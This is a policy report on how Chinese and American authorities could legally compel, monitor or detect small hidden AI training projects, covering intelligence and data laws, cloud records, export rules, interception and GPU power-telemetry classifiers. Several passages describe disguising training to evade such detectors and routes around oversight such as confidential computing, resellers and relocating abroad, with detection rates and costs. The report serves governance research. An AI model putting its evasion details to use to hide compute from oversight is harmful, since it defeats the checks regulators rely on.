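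Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or to leak trade secrets and personal information. Anyone may report an abuse under Article 27, and the authority that receives the report must investigate promptly. A company can therefore complain about a demand it thinks is unlawful, but the law provides no way to suspend the demand during the investigation. If officers decide that someone has obstructed them, state security or the police can detain that person for up to 15 days, and serious cases can lead to prosecution.

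### Whether the duty follows companies abroad

*Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017), written soon after the law passed, gives what has become the standard broad reading of it. Tanner argues that earlier security laws mostly required people to protect China against spies, while this one requires them to help China's own spies. He also points out that the law never defines "intelligence". Article 2 ties intelligence work to President Xi Jinping's "overall" concept of national security, which extends to economic, technological and cultural matters. The law gives people and companies no explicit right to refuse.

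Carlsson argues that the duty to cooperate binds Chinese citizens wherever they live, and that it binds a foreign company's branch in China but not the parent abroad. She argues that it can also extend to a Chinese group's foreign subsidiaries, because a company generally takes its nationality from its parent's seat. The parent could tell its subsidiaries to cooperate.

Huawei commissioned the best-known argument for a narrower duty, an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* (Yang, 2019) compares the opinion's main claims with the views of other lawyers. Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law empowers officials to demand a backdoor (a hidden way into equipment), that agents cannot make a company act against its legitimate interests, and that the intelligence law does not cover Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China.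 A Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs similarly said that China asks its companies to obey local law abroad.

Huawei's opponents attacked the independence of Zhong Lun's opinion. The London firm Clifford Chance reviewed the opinion and called its analysis sound, but Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* quotes the review's disclaimer that it "should not be construed as constituting a legal opinion" on Chinese law. Sinopsis also objected that Zhong Lun's managing partner holds a Communist Party post.

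Some people with no client to defend also read the law narrowly. Gu Bin, a legal scholar in Beijing, argued in the Financial Times that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work must be defensive. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) suggested that he was taking part in an official effort to defend the law, which is a reason to check his argument but does not refute it. Jeremy Daum, an American who writes for the website China Law Translate, reached a partly similar view in 2024. He noted that Article 7 has no penalty of its own and applies only "according to law", which could make it subject to other statutes, such as the one protecting personal information. He thought the best clue to the law's purpose was Article 11, under which agencies should collect intelligence on conduct that harms China's security or interests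 and that foreigners carry out, direct, fund or join.

A draft of May 2017 listed those who had to help, including state organs, the armed forces, political parties, companies and citizens. The final text of Article 7 names only "organisations" and "citizens". Tanner read the shorter list as a softening, while Carlsson thinks the legislature chose a word broad enough to cover everyone. A company is an organisation in any ordinary sense, so the change probably exempted no one.

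Daum's point about penalties is stronger, because the National Intelligence Law punishes obstruction and a polite refusal may not count as obstruction. Tanner had noticed the same gap and worried that officials would fill it themselves. A rule on counter-espionage work, quoted in *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* (Hoffman and Kania, 2018), gives his worry some support. Under that rule, refusing help that the law requires shows an intention to obstruct. The rule does not apply to the National Intelligence Law, but state security officers work under both.

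Several critics of the Zhong Lun opinion think the wording of the law matters less than the state's power. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, found the opinion unconvincing. He argued in *Huawei* that the government can pressure a company in many ways besides prosecution and is not really constrained by law. Carlsson similarly holds that the 2017 law confirmed an existing practice. Daum largely agrees on this point, since he accepts that a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist whatever Article 7 means.

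There is little public evidence of the law being used. Yang reported in 2019 that nobody had tested it on a question like Huawei's. Chinese investigators evidently got data from companies long before Article 7 existed. In the best-known case, a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison in 2005 after Yahoo supplied information about his emails.

The long American fight over TikTok produced little more evidence of such requests. *The Exception That Persists* (Wang and Lee, 2026) recounts that ByteDance admitted in 2022 that employees had improperly obtained the data of two American journalists. In 2025 the Irish data regulator fined TikTok €530 million over unlawful transfers of data to China. Both episodes show that staff or systems in a Chinese group could reach foreign users' data, but not that Chinese intelligence asked for it. TikTok argued that Congress had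 presented no evidence of the danger. Ginsburg (2024), writing for a federal appeals court, nevertheless found the government's national security reasons compelling, and the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok a few weeks later. Wang and Lee criticise the courts for accepting predictions of harm in place of proof. Article 7 obliges anyone who receives a request to keep it secret, so we can infer rather little from the lack of public cases about how often the agencies ask.

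The dispute over Article 7 makes almost no difference to a search inside China, because other laws require companies there to help. It matters for a Chinese cloud provider's data centre abroad, for example in Singapore. Beijing has a legal claim on the provider's records there under the broad reading, but under the narrow one it can only put informal pressure on the parent company, which may well be enough to get them.

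### The laws for everyday demands

If Daum is right about Article 11, an agency might find the National Intelligence Law hard to use when investigating a Chinese start-up with no foreign ties. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, does not have this problem. It requires "network operators", which means nearly any business that runs a computer network, to give technical support to police and state security officers who are protecting national security or investigating crimes. Tanner thought companies would face their heaviest burdens when officials used the two laws together, because the Cybersecurity Law gives officials much more specific access to company networks.

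Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Mondaq's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* says they changed the penalties but not operators' duties, and that the law still applies to networks inside China. A new article promises state support for AI research and training infrastructure, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, but does not require anyone to report an AI project. The amendments also widened a provision against foreigners. Zhang (2026), in the Law Library of Congress note *China*, explains that it used to cover harm to critical infrastructure. Overseas parties are now liable for any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, and if the consequences are grave, the authorities can freeze their assets or impose other sanctions. That could apply to an American agency that broke into a Chinese company's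 servers, though it would do little to deter one.

The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security lawfully seek data for national security or a criminal case. Article 36 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval, with fines of up to 5 million yuan. A Chinese cloud company with an office in California could therefore receive an American order that it cannot obey without breaking Chinese law. Article 36 does not mention foreign intelligence agencies, but someone who secretly passed files to one would probably fall under the Counter-Espionage Law.

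China's Counter-Espionage Law helps the state gather information and makes it harder for outsiders to do so. China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal* (2020) summarises the original 2014 version as saying that people whom officers ask for evidence about spying "may not refuse". The revised text, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), widened the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to include stealing or illegally providing any other documents, data or materials that bear on national security. NCSC (2023), the American government's counterintelligence centre, warned that ordinary business activities could now count as spying and that American companies' Chinese employees might have to help Chinese intelligence.

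Carlsson expects Chinese and foreign companies to become reluctant to do thorough background checks on business partners, and notes that China has detained several foreign professionals since the law took effect. This makes a project like B harder to find from outside. An analyst in Beijing who collected records of hiring and chip purchases for a foreign client would take a real risk, even if every document were public.

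Article 18 of the Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 contains the most explicit duty to decrypt. It requires telecoms companies and internet service providers to supply technical interfaces, decryption and other help to agencies that are preventing or investigating terrorism. To use it against an AI project, officials would need at least a claimed link to terrorism. Even then, a provider can decrypt customers' data only if it holds the keys or has some other way in.

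Since September 2021, companies that make network products have had to report security flaws to China's industry ministry within two days of learning of them, so the state gets this information without having to ask about a particular customer. The official aim is to get flaws repaired, but China's state hackers could also use early reports to break into computers whose owners have not yet fixed the flaws, including those of an AI project.

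### What the state can already see

Chinese agencies also start with more information than American ones, because companies routinely collect or file much of it. Under the Cybersecurity Law, customers must give their real identity to get an internet connection, a phone line or a messaging account, and a 2022 law against telecoms fraud applies the same rule to cloud services and server hosting. Operators must keep network logs for at least six months. An officer trying to identify who had rented 64 GPUs in Shanghai could therefore ask the provider for a verified name and a record of connections, although these would not show what the customer had computed.

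The state may learn a little more from reports on data security. National Law Review's *China Newsletter* (2026) describes rules, in force since 20 August 2026, that require organisations handling "important data" to assess their security risks every year and report to the authorities. The regulators share these reports with the police and state security. Official commentary gives starting to train an AI model as an example of a change that could call for an extra assessment. A hospital group that began training a model on sensitive records might therefore alert the state to an AI project that nobody was looking for. A start-up that trained on ordinary web text would probably not have to report, because the rules only encourage holders of general data to assess themselves once every three years.

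China's AI-specific filing rules apply to services that can influence the public. Since 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services with similar influence have also had to undergo a security assessment, and regulators have cleared several hundred such services. The filings give officials the companies' names and some information about their models. But the generative AI rules exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China. That exemption covers most small hidden projects, including a company that trains a powerful model only for its own use.

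It's unclear whether China keeps a national register of computing capacity. The government has been trying to link public computing centres into a national network, which presumably requires an inventory of participating centres. That inventory would not oblige a private company to declare 500 chips in its own building, and no publicly known rule does. The state can look for unregistered machines in other ways, as it did in its campaign against cryptocurrency mining. Its routine records cover people who rent computing or sell AI to the public far better than they cover a company that does neither.

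### How this differs from American law

American law requires a court's approval for most demands made inside the United States, either for each target or, under Section 702, for the yearly rules. None of the Chinese powers described above requires a court's approval. Where Chinese law asks for approval, an official gives it, and the National Intelligence Law does not say which one. The contrast is much weaker when the target is a foreigner abroad, such as a Chinese engineer in Shenzhen, because Executive Order 12333 does not require a judge's approval either.

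Chinese law also has no equivalent of the "US person", someone whose nationality or residence means the state must meet a stricter legal test. The duty to help falls mainly on citizens, and Article 16 allows officers to question any individual. Daum's narrow reading would limit intelligence collection to matters with a foreign element, but the Cybersecurity Law would still require operators to help with any national security case. A Chinese citizen working alone on a legal AI project is therefore within the state's legal reach, unlike the American in Project D.

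Chinese and American companies differ most in what they can do about a demand they think is wrong. The American data centre operator that fought its Section 702 directive won in court, and Microsoft won an appeal against a demand for emails stored in Dublin, but Congress later changed the law in both cases. American secrecy rules can keep such disputes hidden from the public for years.

Yang found no public example of a company resisting a data request from Beijing, except by leaving the country. An anonymous partner at a Chinese law firm told her that China "does not have such a litigation path". Zhong Lun replied that such cases are rare and that the absence of a published precedent is normal. Companies may also resist quietly, by delaying or claiming they no longer have the data, and outsiders would never hear of it. But a company that announced its refusal would risk punishment for revealing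 a state secret as well as for obstruction.

### The projects under Chinese law

Project B, the Chinese company with 500 chips in its own building, has no good legal defence against its own government. Once officials know about it, they can enter the building under Article 16 and require technical help under the Cybersecurity Law. But they may not know about it, because B rents nothing from a cloud provider and may have nothing to file if it offers no public service and holds no important data. Local officials may still have heard of it, perhaps because it asked them for a subsidy or a bigger power supply.

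None of this helps an American agency. Article 36 of the Data Security Law would forbid B to answer an American court order and would stop B's Chinese suppliers from handing over data stored in China. Beijing may know B as an ordinary local employer while B is completely hidden from Washington. Washington could ask Beijing to share what it knows, but Beijing would have little reason to do so if B were working for the Chinese government or giving China an advantage.

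If the foreign company in Project A rented its 64 GPUs from a Chinese provider, what the Chinese state could obtain would depend mainly on where the machines were. In a data centre in China, the state could get the customer's identity, the connection records and probably any stored files that the provider could read. If the machines were in Singapore, the Cybersecurity Law would not apply to them. Beijing would have to rely on the National Intelligence Law, whose reach is disputed, or ask the parent company in China, whose administrators may be able to see the records. An American agency could work with the government of Singapore but would have no lawful way to make the provider hand over data stored in China.

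Volunteers in Project C who live in China have registered their internet connections under their real names. If Carlsson is right, Chinese citizens in the group must help their government even if they live in Berlin. One cooperative member may be enough, because people who train a model together normally all hold its code and some version of its weights. One American member who talks to the FBI may also be enough, but an American can refuse an interview, while the law requires the Chinese member to help.

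## Obtaining records from cloud providers

Of the four example projects, Project A leaves the most records with third parties. It rents its 64 GPUs from an American company, which has to know whom to bill, for which machines and for how long. That company could probably also work out whether Project A is training a model, although it has little reason to check.

### What the provider holds and which orders reach it

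Cloud providers keep records on GPU customers mainly to bill them and to keep the machines running. The invoices show roughly how big a project is. If A pays $2 an hour for each chip and never switches them off, its monthly bill is about $92,000. Connection logs show the internet addresses that staff sign in from. Engineers often record each server's power use, temperature and network traffic, because odd readings can mean a failing part. The provider's disks may also hold the customer's training data, code and model weights.

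| Record | What it could show | Order in a criminal case | Intelligence powers that could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, means of payment | who is behind the account | subpoena | Section 702 directive, national security letter |
| Chip types and hours | the size of the project | subpoena for the type of service and session times, court order for more detail | Section 702 directive |
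| Connection logs | where the staff sign in from | subpoena for the customer's own addresses, court order for the rest | Section 702 directive, FISA Title IV |
| Power and network readings | whether the chips are training a model | probably a court order | untested |
| Stored files | code, data and the model itself | search warrant | Section 702 directive, FISA Titles I and III |

A directive can still be used only against a foreigner abroad whom a certification covers. No published ruling deals with power readings, but the Stored Communications Act lets a judge order disclosure of any "record or other information pertaining to a subscriber", which seems broad enough to include them.

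National security letters may be of limited use for obtaining records from cloud providers. The statute that authorizes them covers providers of "wire or electronic communication service", and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 treats renting out storage or processing as a separate business. A company that only rents GPUs could therefore argue that a letter does not bind it, though the bank that handles its customers' payments could not make the same argument.

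A court order also yields only the records a provider has kept. Investigators can make a provider preserve its existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while they apply for an order. But the United States, unlike China, has no general law requiring cloud companies to keep connection logs. Second-by-second power readings take up storage and soon stop being useful to engineers, so a provider may delete them long before investigators ask for them.

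### How to tell training from serving

Workload classification means using measurements such as power use and network traffic to infer what a customer is computing. For an agency, the most useful distinction is between training a model and serving one (running a finished model to answer requests).

Training repeats a cycle in which the chips run a batch of examples through the model (the forward pass), work backwards to calculate how each of the model's numbers should change (the backward pass), and then change them (the optimizer update). Serving needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text uses about three times as much energy as just processing it. During the optimizer update, the chips mostly wait for memory, and their power draw dips briefly. When many chips train one model together, they also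 pause in each cycle to exchange results, so the group's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Serving has no steady rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) found in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that much of this shows up in readings Nvidia GPUs already report. They recorded nine of these readings once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, without slowing the chip. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the latest data-centre hardware. Some runs trained AI models, some served them, and others did unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining. A random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, classified the readings with 98.2% accuracy. It missed about 1% of the training and mistook about 3% of the other work for training.

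Rahman and Tajdari also tried to defeat their own program. Over five rounds, they invented new ways to disguise training and then taught the program to recognise them. It always learned to catch disguises it had seen, so testing it on unfamiliar types was more informative. It caught 95.2% of these on average, or 92.2% when the average included attackers who had studied the program. It caught only between 43% and 87% of those attackers' training. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Scher and Barnett, but he and Tajdari published their code and invited others to beat the program.

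Software produces these readings, so whoever controls the machine can forge them. They are therefore poor evidence about a company that owns its chips, such as Project B. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls only its own programs, not the provider's system, but this is not true of every rental. Some customers rent a whole server with none of the provider's software on it, and in many other arrangements the driver that reports the readings runs inside the customer's own virtual machine. In either case, the provider would have to measure the server from outside.

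*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a program that distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it. The program used five-second recordings from a probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The probe took ten million readings a second, but a much cheaper instrument might do, because accuracy hardly fell with only one reading in 256. A customer cannot forge this measurement, but somebody has to install the probe, and it is not yet clear whether the result holds for other chips.

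A meter on the cable that supplies a whole data centre would be easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program designed to find the once-a-second rhythm in such a meter's readings. The rhythm drifts, because every cycle has to wait for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. The program therefore looks for the strongest rhythm that changes only gradually, a method borrowed from sonar. With at least two readings a second, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs and raised a false alarm 1% of the time. All the power readings came from a simulation, so no one yet knows how well it would work in a real data centre.

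### Why small projects are harder to classify

In that simulation, one main job uses 90% of the computing power, and four small training runs, included as background noise, use 1.25% each. Project A's 64 GPUs would be the same share of a data centre with about 5,000 chips, so a meter on the whole building would also fail to pick out A. The provider can avoid this problem by measuring individual servers, since A would fill only eight of the usual eight-GPU machines.

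A project of A's size is fairly easy to recognise at the server level. Rahman and Tajdari's program caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran across several GPUs, because the chips have to exchange data in a way that is hard to imitate. It missed about 6% of training on a single GPU on average, excluding attackers who had studied the program.

Both teams had the most trouble detecting light fine-tuning (further training of a finished model that changes only a small part of it) when it was mixed in with ordinary serving. Gargiulo and Kulp's program caught 48% to 88% of it when the disguise was new to the program. They raised the figure to at least 98% by adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power during the optimizer update. But they wrote the rule after seeing what the program had missed, so it would probably do less well against a new disguise. Small projects are also likely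 to use light fine-tuning.

Disguising AI training slows it down or requires more computing. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by 28% to 69%. Kimpson and colleagues found only one disguise that worked against their meter, and in small trials it required 93% to 267% more computing to train a model equally well. At least 87% of runs using that disguise were still detected within a day. A project with plenty of money might accept these losses, but a small one has less computing power to waste.

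Training and serving may also become harder to tell apart as their designs converge, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Reinforcement learning already blurs the difference, because the model spends much of its training time generating answers for a program to grade, and it also generates answers when it serves customers.

Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that classifying work from power use would probably be difficult against a determined state. They preferred to limit how fast data can move in and out of a group of chips, for example 128, so that the group could be used to answer questions but could not usefully join a large training run elsewhere. This would not hinder Project A, whose 64 chips would fit inside one group and could train together at full speed. Proposals for checking international agreements often leave out small projects on purpose. *Verifying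 International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller work.

Even a perfect classifier would show only that a customer is training a model. Universities and start-ups train models every day, and power readings cannot show whether a model is meant to design pathogens or play chess.

### One account or every customer

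An agency needs a suspect before it can seek an order about a named account. To find a project that nobody suspects, it would have to search every customer's records for signs of training, and American law makes that much harder. Since 2015, Congress has required the government to name a specific person, account, address or device, or something similarly narrow, when it uses Title IV or a national security letter. Collection under Section 702 also requires a selector, such as an email address.

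The closest known precedent for a search of every customer is an order to Yahoo. Reuters reported in October 2016 that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email for the American government. The New York Times then reported that a surveillance court judge had issued the order, and that the software looked for a digital signature linked to a state-sponsored terrorist organisation. Yahoo had adapted a filter it already used against spam and child abuse images. Yahoo called the Reuters article misleading and said that the scanning it described did not exist on its systems, which left open whether it had existed in 2015. As far as is publicly known, the order is still secret, so lawyers can only guess at the court's reasoning.

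A large provider could run an equivalent scan for AI training without much technical difficulty. It would record the power use of every GPU server, run a classifier on the readings, discard jobs too small to matter and customers in the United States, and give the agency the remaining names. The scan would expose less than Yahoo's did, since power readings don't contain messages. But the list would be long. If 10,000 of a provider's customers were not training, Rahman and Tajdari's error rate would put about 300 of them on the list by mistake, along with everyone training for ordinary reasons.

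The legal difference matters more. If the newspapers were right, Yahoo was looking for something that only the target was likely to use, so a match was itself evidence against the sender. But a match for AI training is not evidence of a link to a foreign power. A judge who had to find probable cause that a foreign power was using each account could not base that finding on a power reading, however accurate. No American surveillance law appears to allow a scan for AI training.

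Governments can get some of the same information through regulation, without accusing anyone. They can require every provider to verify its customers' identities, and perhaps to report certain kinds of customers.

### The rules on knowing the customer

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department proposed a rule three years later. It would have required providers to collect names, addresses and payment details, and to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement came from an executive order by President Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The department does not appear to have finalized the rule, so American providers still decide how much information to ask customers for.

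The US government has done more about Chinese customers, using export controls. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls, barred exports of the best AI chips to China. A year later it extended the ban to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. Chinese companies concluded that they could still rent the chips abroad but not buy them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centres multiplied in Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbours. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power was a service, not an export.

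On 19 November 2026, BIS reversed that position with a rule that took effect the same day. Supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now requires a licence if the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Total processing performance is the government's measure of a chip's power. TechCrunch calculated that the limit equals about 750 H100s, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

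A data centre that already sells more than this to such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) says the purpose is to prevent companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

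The rule also creates records, because BIS expects chip suppliers to keep evidence of how the foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether companies in the restricted countries own or control those customers. If a data centre will not provide enough information, the supplier has to treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The checks also cover customers who come through an intermediary. Separately, Nvidia will no longer sell AI chips to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

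These checks are useful for finding small projects mostly as a side effect. A single customer would reach the limit only near the top of the small range, at 750 chips or more. But a data centre must find out who owns its customers, including those with 64 chips, to know whether it is below the limit. The checks do not reveal what a customer is computing.

The rule may not survive a lawsuit. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority to license remote access to chips and to punish violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had lobbied for the Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new statute, and then issued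 its rule without one. A data centre that challenged the rule would surely cite this.

The Remote Access Security Act looks unlikely to pass this year. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add three other chip bills to the annual defence bill, but the Act is not among them. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. They may also want to change it, since IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

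### What companies find without an order

Companies can look for suspicious customers on their own initiative, and AI developers have found some. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese AI companies. Anthropic said the companies were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. It linked the accounts through details such as shared payment methods, similar timing and internet addresses. Google reported the same month that someone had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts, trying to make it reveal its reasoning. OpenAI told a House committee that people connected with DeepSeek had found ways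 around its restrictions.

These are accusations by competitors, who have an interest in tighter rules on Chinese AI, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs. The counts are probably more reliable than the claims about who was responsible, because a company can count its own accounts but has to infer who controls them. Still, Anthropic found thousands of connected accounts without a court order or a tip from an intelligence agency.

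The three companies it named are not small, but distillation also appeals to small projects because training on a stronger model's answers reduces the computing power they need. A team with too few chips for anyone to notice might need hundreds of thousands of those answers, and the developer that supplied them would have a record of every one.

A company that rents out GPUs does not normally monitor what its customers are doing, and it loses no money when a paying customer trains a model on its machines. If it did notice something suspicious, the Stored Communications Act would generally prevent it from volunteering the customer's records to the government, except in cases such as an emergency that threatens someone's life or a need to protect its own property. In June 2026 two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse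 to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Reporting would be voluntary, so the bill would help only when a provider suspects a customer.

### Data stored in another country

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the servers are. If Project A's American provider moved A's files to a data centre in Frankfurt, a warrant would still cover them. The Act does not lower the standard for getting a warrant, so the fact that A is training an AI model would not be enough to justify one.

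A provider that obeys an American order for data held abroad may break the law of the country where the data is. Under the European Union's data protection regulation, a foreign court's order for personal data is enforceable only under an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. China's Data Security Law is stricter. The CLOUD Act gives providers a special right to challenge an order that conflicts with the law of a country that has signed an agreement with the United States under the Act, as Britain and Australia have. France and China have not, so a provider whose order conflicts with their laws depends on an American judge deciding to give weight to the foreign law.

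In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned Anton Carniaux, the legal affairs director of Microsoft's French subsidiary. A senator asked him under oath whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without France's consent. He said that he could not, and added that it had never happened. The question was about public-sector data, but the law that lets American authorities demand such data also covers the files of a company that rents GPUs. His answer explains why some European governments want providers with no American parent, which would leave American investigators with fewer companies to ask.

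### Where the provider's records run out

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted while it is in use, so that the machine's owner cannot read it. Nvidia has offered it on data-centre GPUs since the H100. If Project A used it and kept the keys, its provider could give investigators with a search warrant only encrypted copies of the project's files. The provider would still know who paid, which chips the project used and for how long, when the staff connected, and how much data went in and out. It could also measure the servers' power draw from outside, and Gargiulo and Kulp's results suggest that this would often be enough to recognise training. An agency could therefore still get evidence that the project exists, but not of what it is for.

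Baker and colleagues propose using the same technology to make chips keep trustworthy logs of their own work, which inspectors could check without seeing the customer's secrets. They rate this as the most transparent option but list severe security problems with it. It would also require the customer to agree to the inspection.

Resellers can hide the end user. A company that rents thousands of GPUs from a large provider may rent them out again in smaller lots, and the large provider's records then show only the reseller. The agency then needs a second order, addressed to the reseller, which may be unenforceable if the reseller is abroad. Small GPU marketplaces, which match people who have spare chips with people who want to rent them, can know very little about either side. The chips may be in someone's home, where nobody records their power draw or expects a legal request.

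### Project A, before and after a move

While A rents from an American provider, what an agency can get depends mostly on who owns A. If a foreign government owns it, the agency could probably use a directive to get everything except perhaps the power readings. No known certification covers private companies, so if A is one, the agency may be able to get only connection records, through a Title IV order. Criminal investigators could subpoena the billing records if they suspected an offence, such as A lying about its ownership to get around export controls.

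Suppose A moves to a Dutch provider that does no business in the United States. American directives, subpoenas and warrants would not bind that company, and the CLOUD Act would not apply to it. Prosecutors could ask the Dutch authorities for help under a treaty, but that requires a criminal case and often takes months. An intelligence agency could ask its Dutch counterpart for help, or try to collect the information itself under Executive Order 12333. If A's staff used American email, Section 702 would be as useful as before, with the same problem over certifications. If A moved instead to an American provider's data centre in Amsterdam, its position under American law would hardly change.

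The Dutch provider almost certainly uses American-designed chips, so the November rule gives Washington some influence over it. If A's parent company is Indian, the rule does not cover A. If the parent is Chinese, A's 64 GPUs come to about a twelfth of the limit, so A would matter only if BIS adds its GPUs to those of the provider's other Chinese customers. Even so, whoever sold the chips should have records of how the provider checks ownership, and the Commerce Department can demand the records that its export rules require. Those records might show that the data centre has a Chinese customer, though not necessarily the customer's name.

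Some host governments are starting to collect their own information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Figures for a whole data centre would not reveal 64 chips, but the Malaysian government would at least know which companies to ask. If A moved to a provider in China, an American agency would have to intercept A's communications or break into its computers.

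## Intercepting communications and analysing encrypted traffic

Even if Project A rented its 64 GPUs in China, where American orders don't bind the provider, its staff would still have to send instructions to the machines and fetch the results over other people's networks. An agency with access to one of those networks can copy the messages. How useful the copy is depends on where the agency makes it and how A encrypts its messages.

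### Where an agency can listen

Undersea cables carry nearly all the data that passes between continents. An agency can tap a cable where it comes ashore, usually with the help of the company that runs it, or on the seabed, as American submarines did with a Soviet naval cable in the 1970s. Documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden gave to journalists in 2013 describe a British programme called Tempora, which copied traffic from cables landing in Britain and kept the content for three days and the metadata for thirty. Agencies can also tap backbone lines on land, and American carriers help the NSA do this under Section 702.

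Satellite links, microwave relays and mobile phones send their signals through the air, so an agency needs only an antenna in the right place to intercept them. The beam from a traditional communications satellite can cover a whole region, which lets an agency listen from a neighbouring country.

An agency can also get messages from the company that runs an email or chat service, either openly with a legal order or in secret. According to the Snowden documents, the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, copied data that Google and Yahoo each sent between their own data centres over unencrypted private lines. Both companies then encrypted those lines.

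An American agency would find it harder to intercept messages from Project B, the Chinese company with 500 chips, than from Project A. B's staff probably use Chinese email and chat services with servers in China, so most of their messages never leave the country. The agency would need access to a network inside China to copy them.

### What encryption hides

Encryption in transit scrambles data as it travels between a user's device and a company's server, where the company decrypts it. Nearly all websites use it, usually through a standard called Transport Layer Security (TLS). With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so even the company carrying the message cannot read it. WhatsApp, Signal and Apple's iMessage work this way.

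Neither kind of encryption hides all the metadata. A network needs addresses to deliver a message, so the internet addresses at both ends stay readable. The time and the amount of data are also visible.

| What the agency wants | Encryption in transit | End-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Content, from a cable or radio link | hidden | hidden |
| Content, from the provider | readable | hidden |
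| Internet addresses, times and volumes, from a cable | visible | visible |
| Who messages whom, from the provider | visible | visible if the provider keeps records |

The last row varies widely between companies. When American prosecutors subpoenaed Signal in 2016, it could supply only the dates an account was created and last connected.

An agency can store encrypted messages in the hope that future computers will be able to decrypt them. That may be worthwhile for diplomatic secrets, but a message about an AI project would probably be useless by the time anyone could read it.

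### Contacts, log-ins and large transfers

Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from the pattern, timing and volume of communications without reading them. Armies used it long before computers, because an enemy that suddenly doubles its radio messages is probably preparing something.

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to the AI frontier, so an agency could start with them. If it had the communications metadata of 10,000 researchers, each with 100 regular contacts, it would have up to a million contacts to consider, most of them relatives, old classmates and others with no part in the work. The agency could keep only the people in touch with several researchers, but those would mostly be other researchers. A change in behaviour might stand out, such as four former colleagues starting to message one another every day and log in to the same server,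 but an ordinary start-up would produce the same pattern as a hidden project.

Engineers usually control remote servers through SSH, a program that encrypts their commands. The opening exchange of an SSH connection is readable, though, so an observer can tell a log-in from a visit to a website. Large cloud companies publish which internet addresses they use in each region. Somebody monitoring A's office internet connection could therefore see that its staff log in every morning to a certain company's machines in Singapore, but not whether those machines have GPUs.

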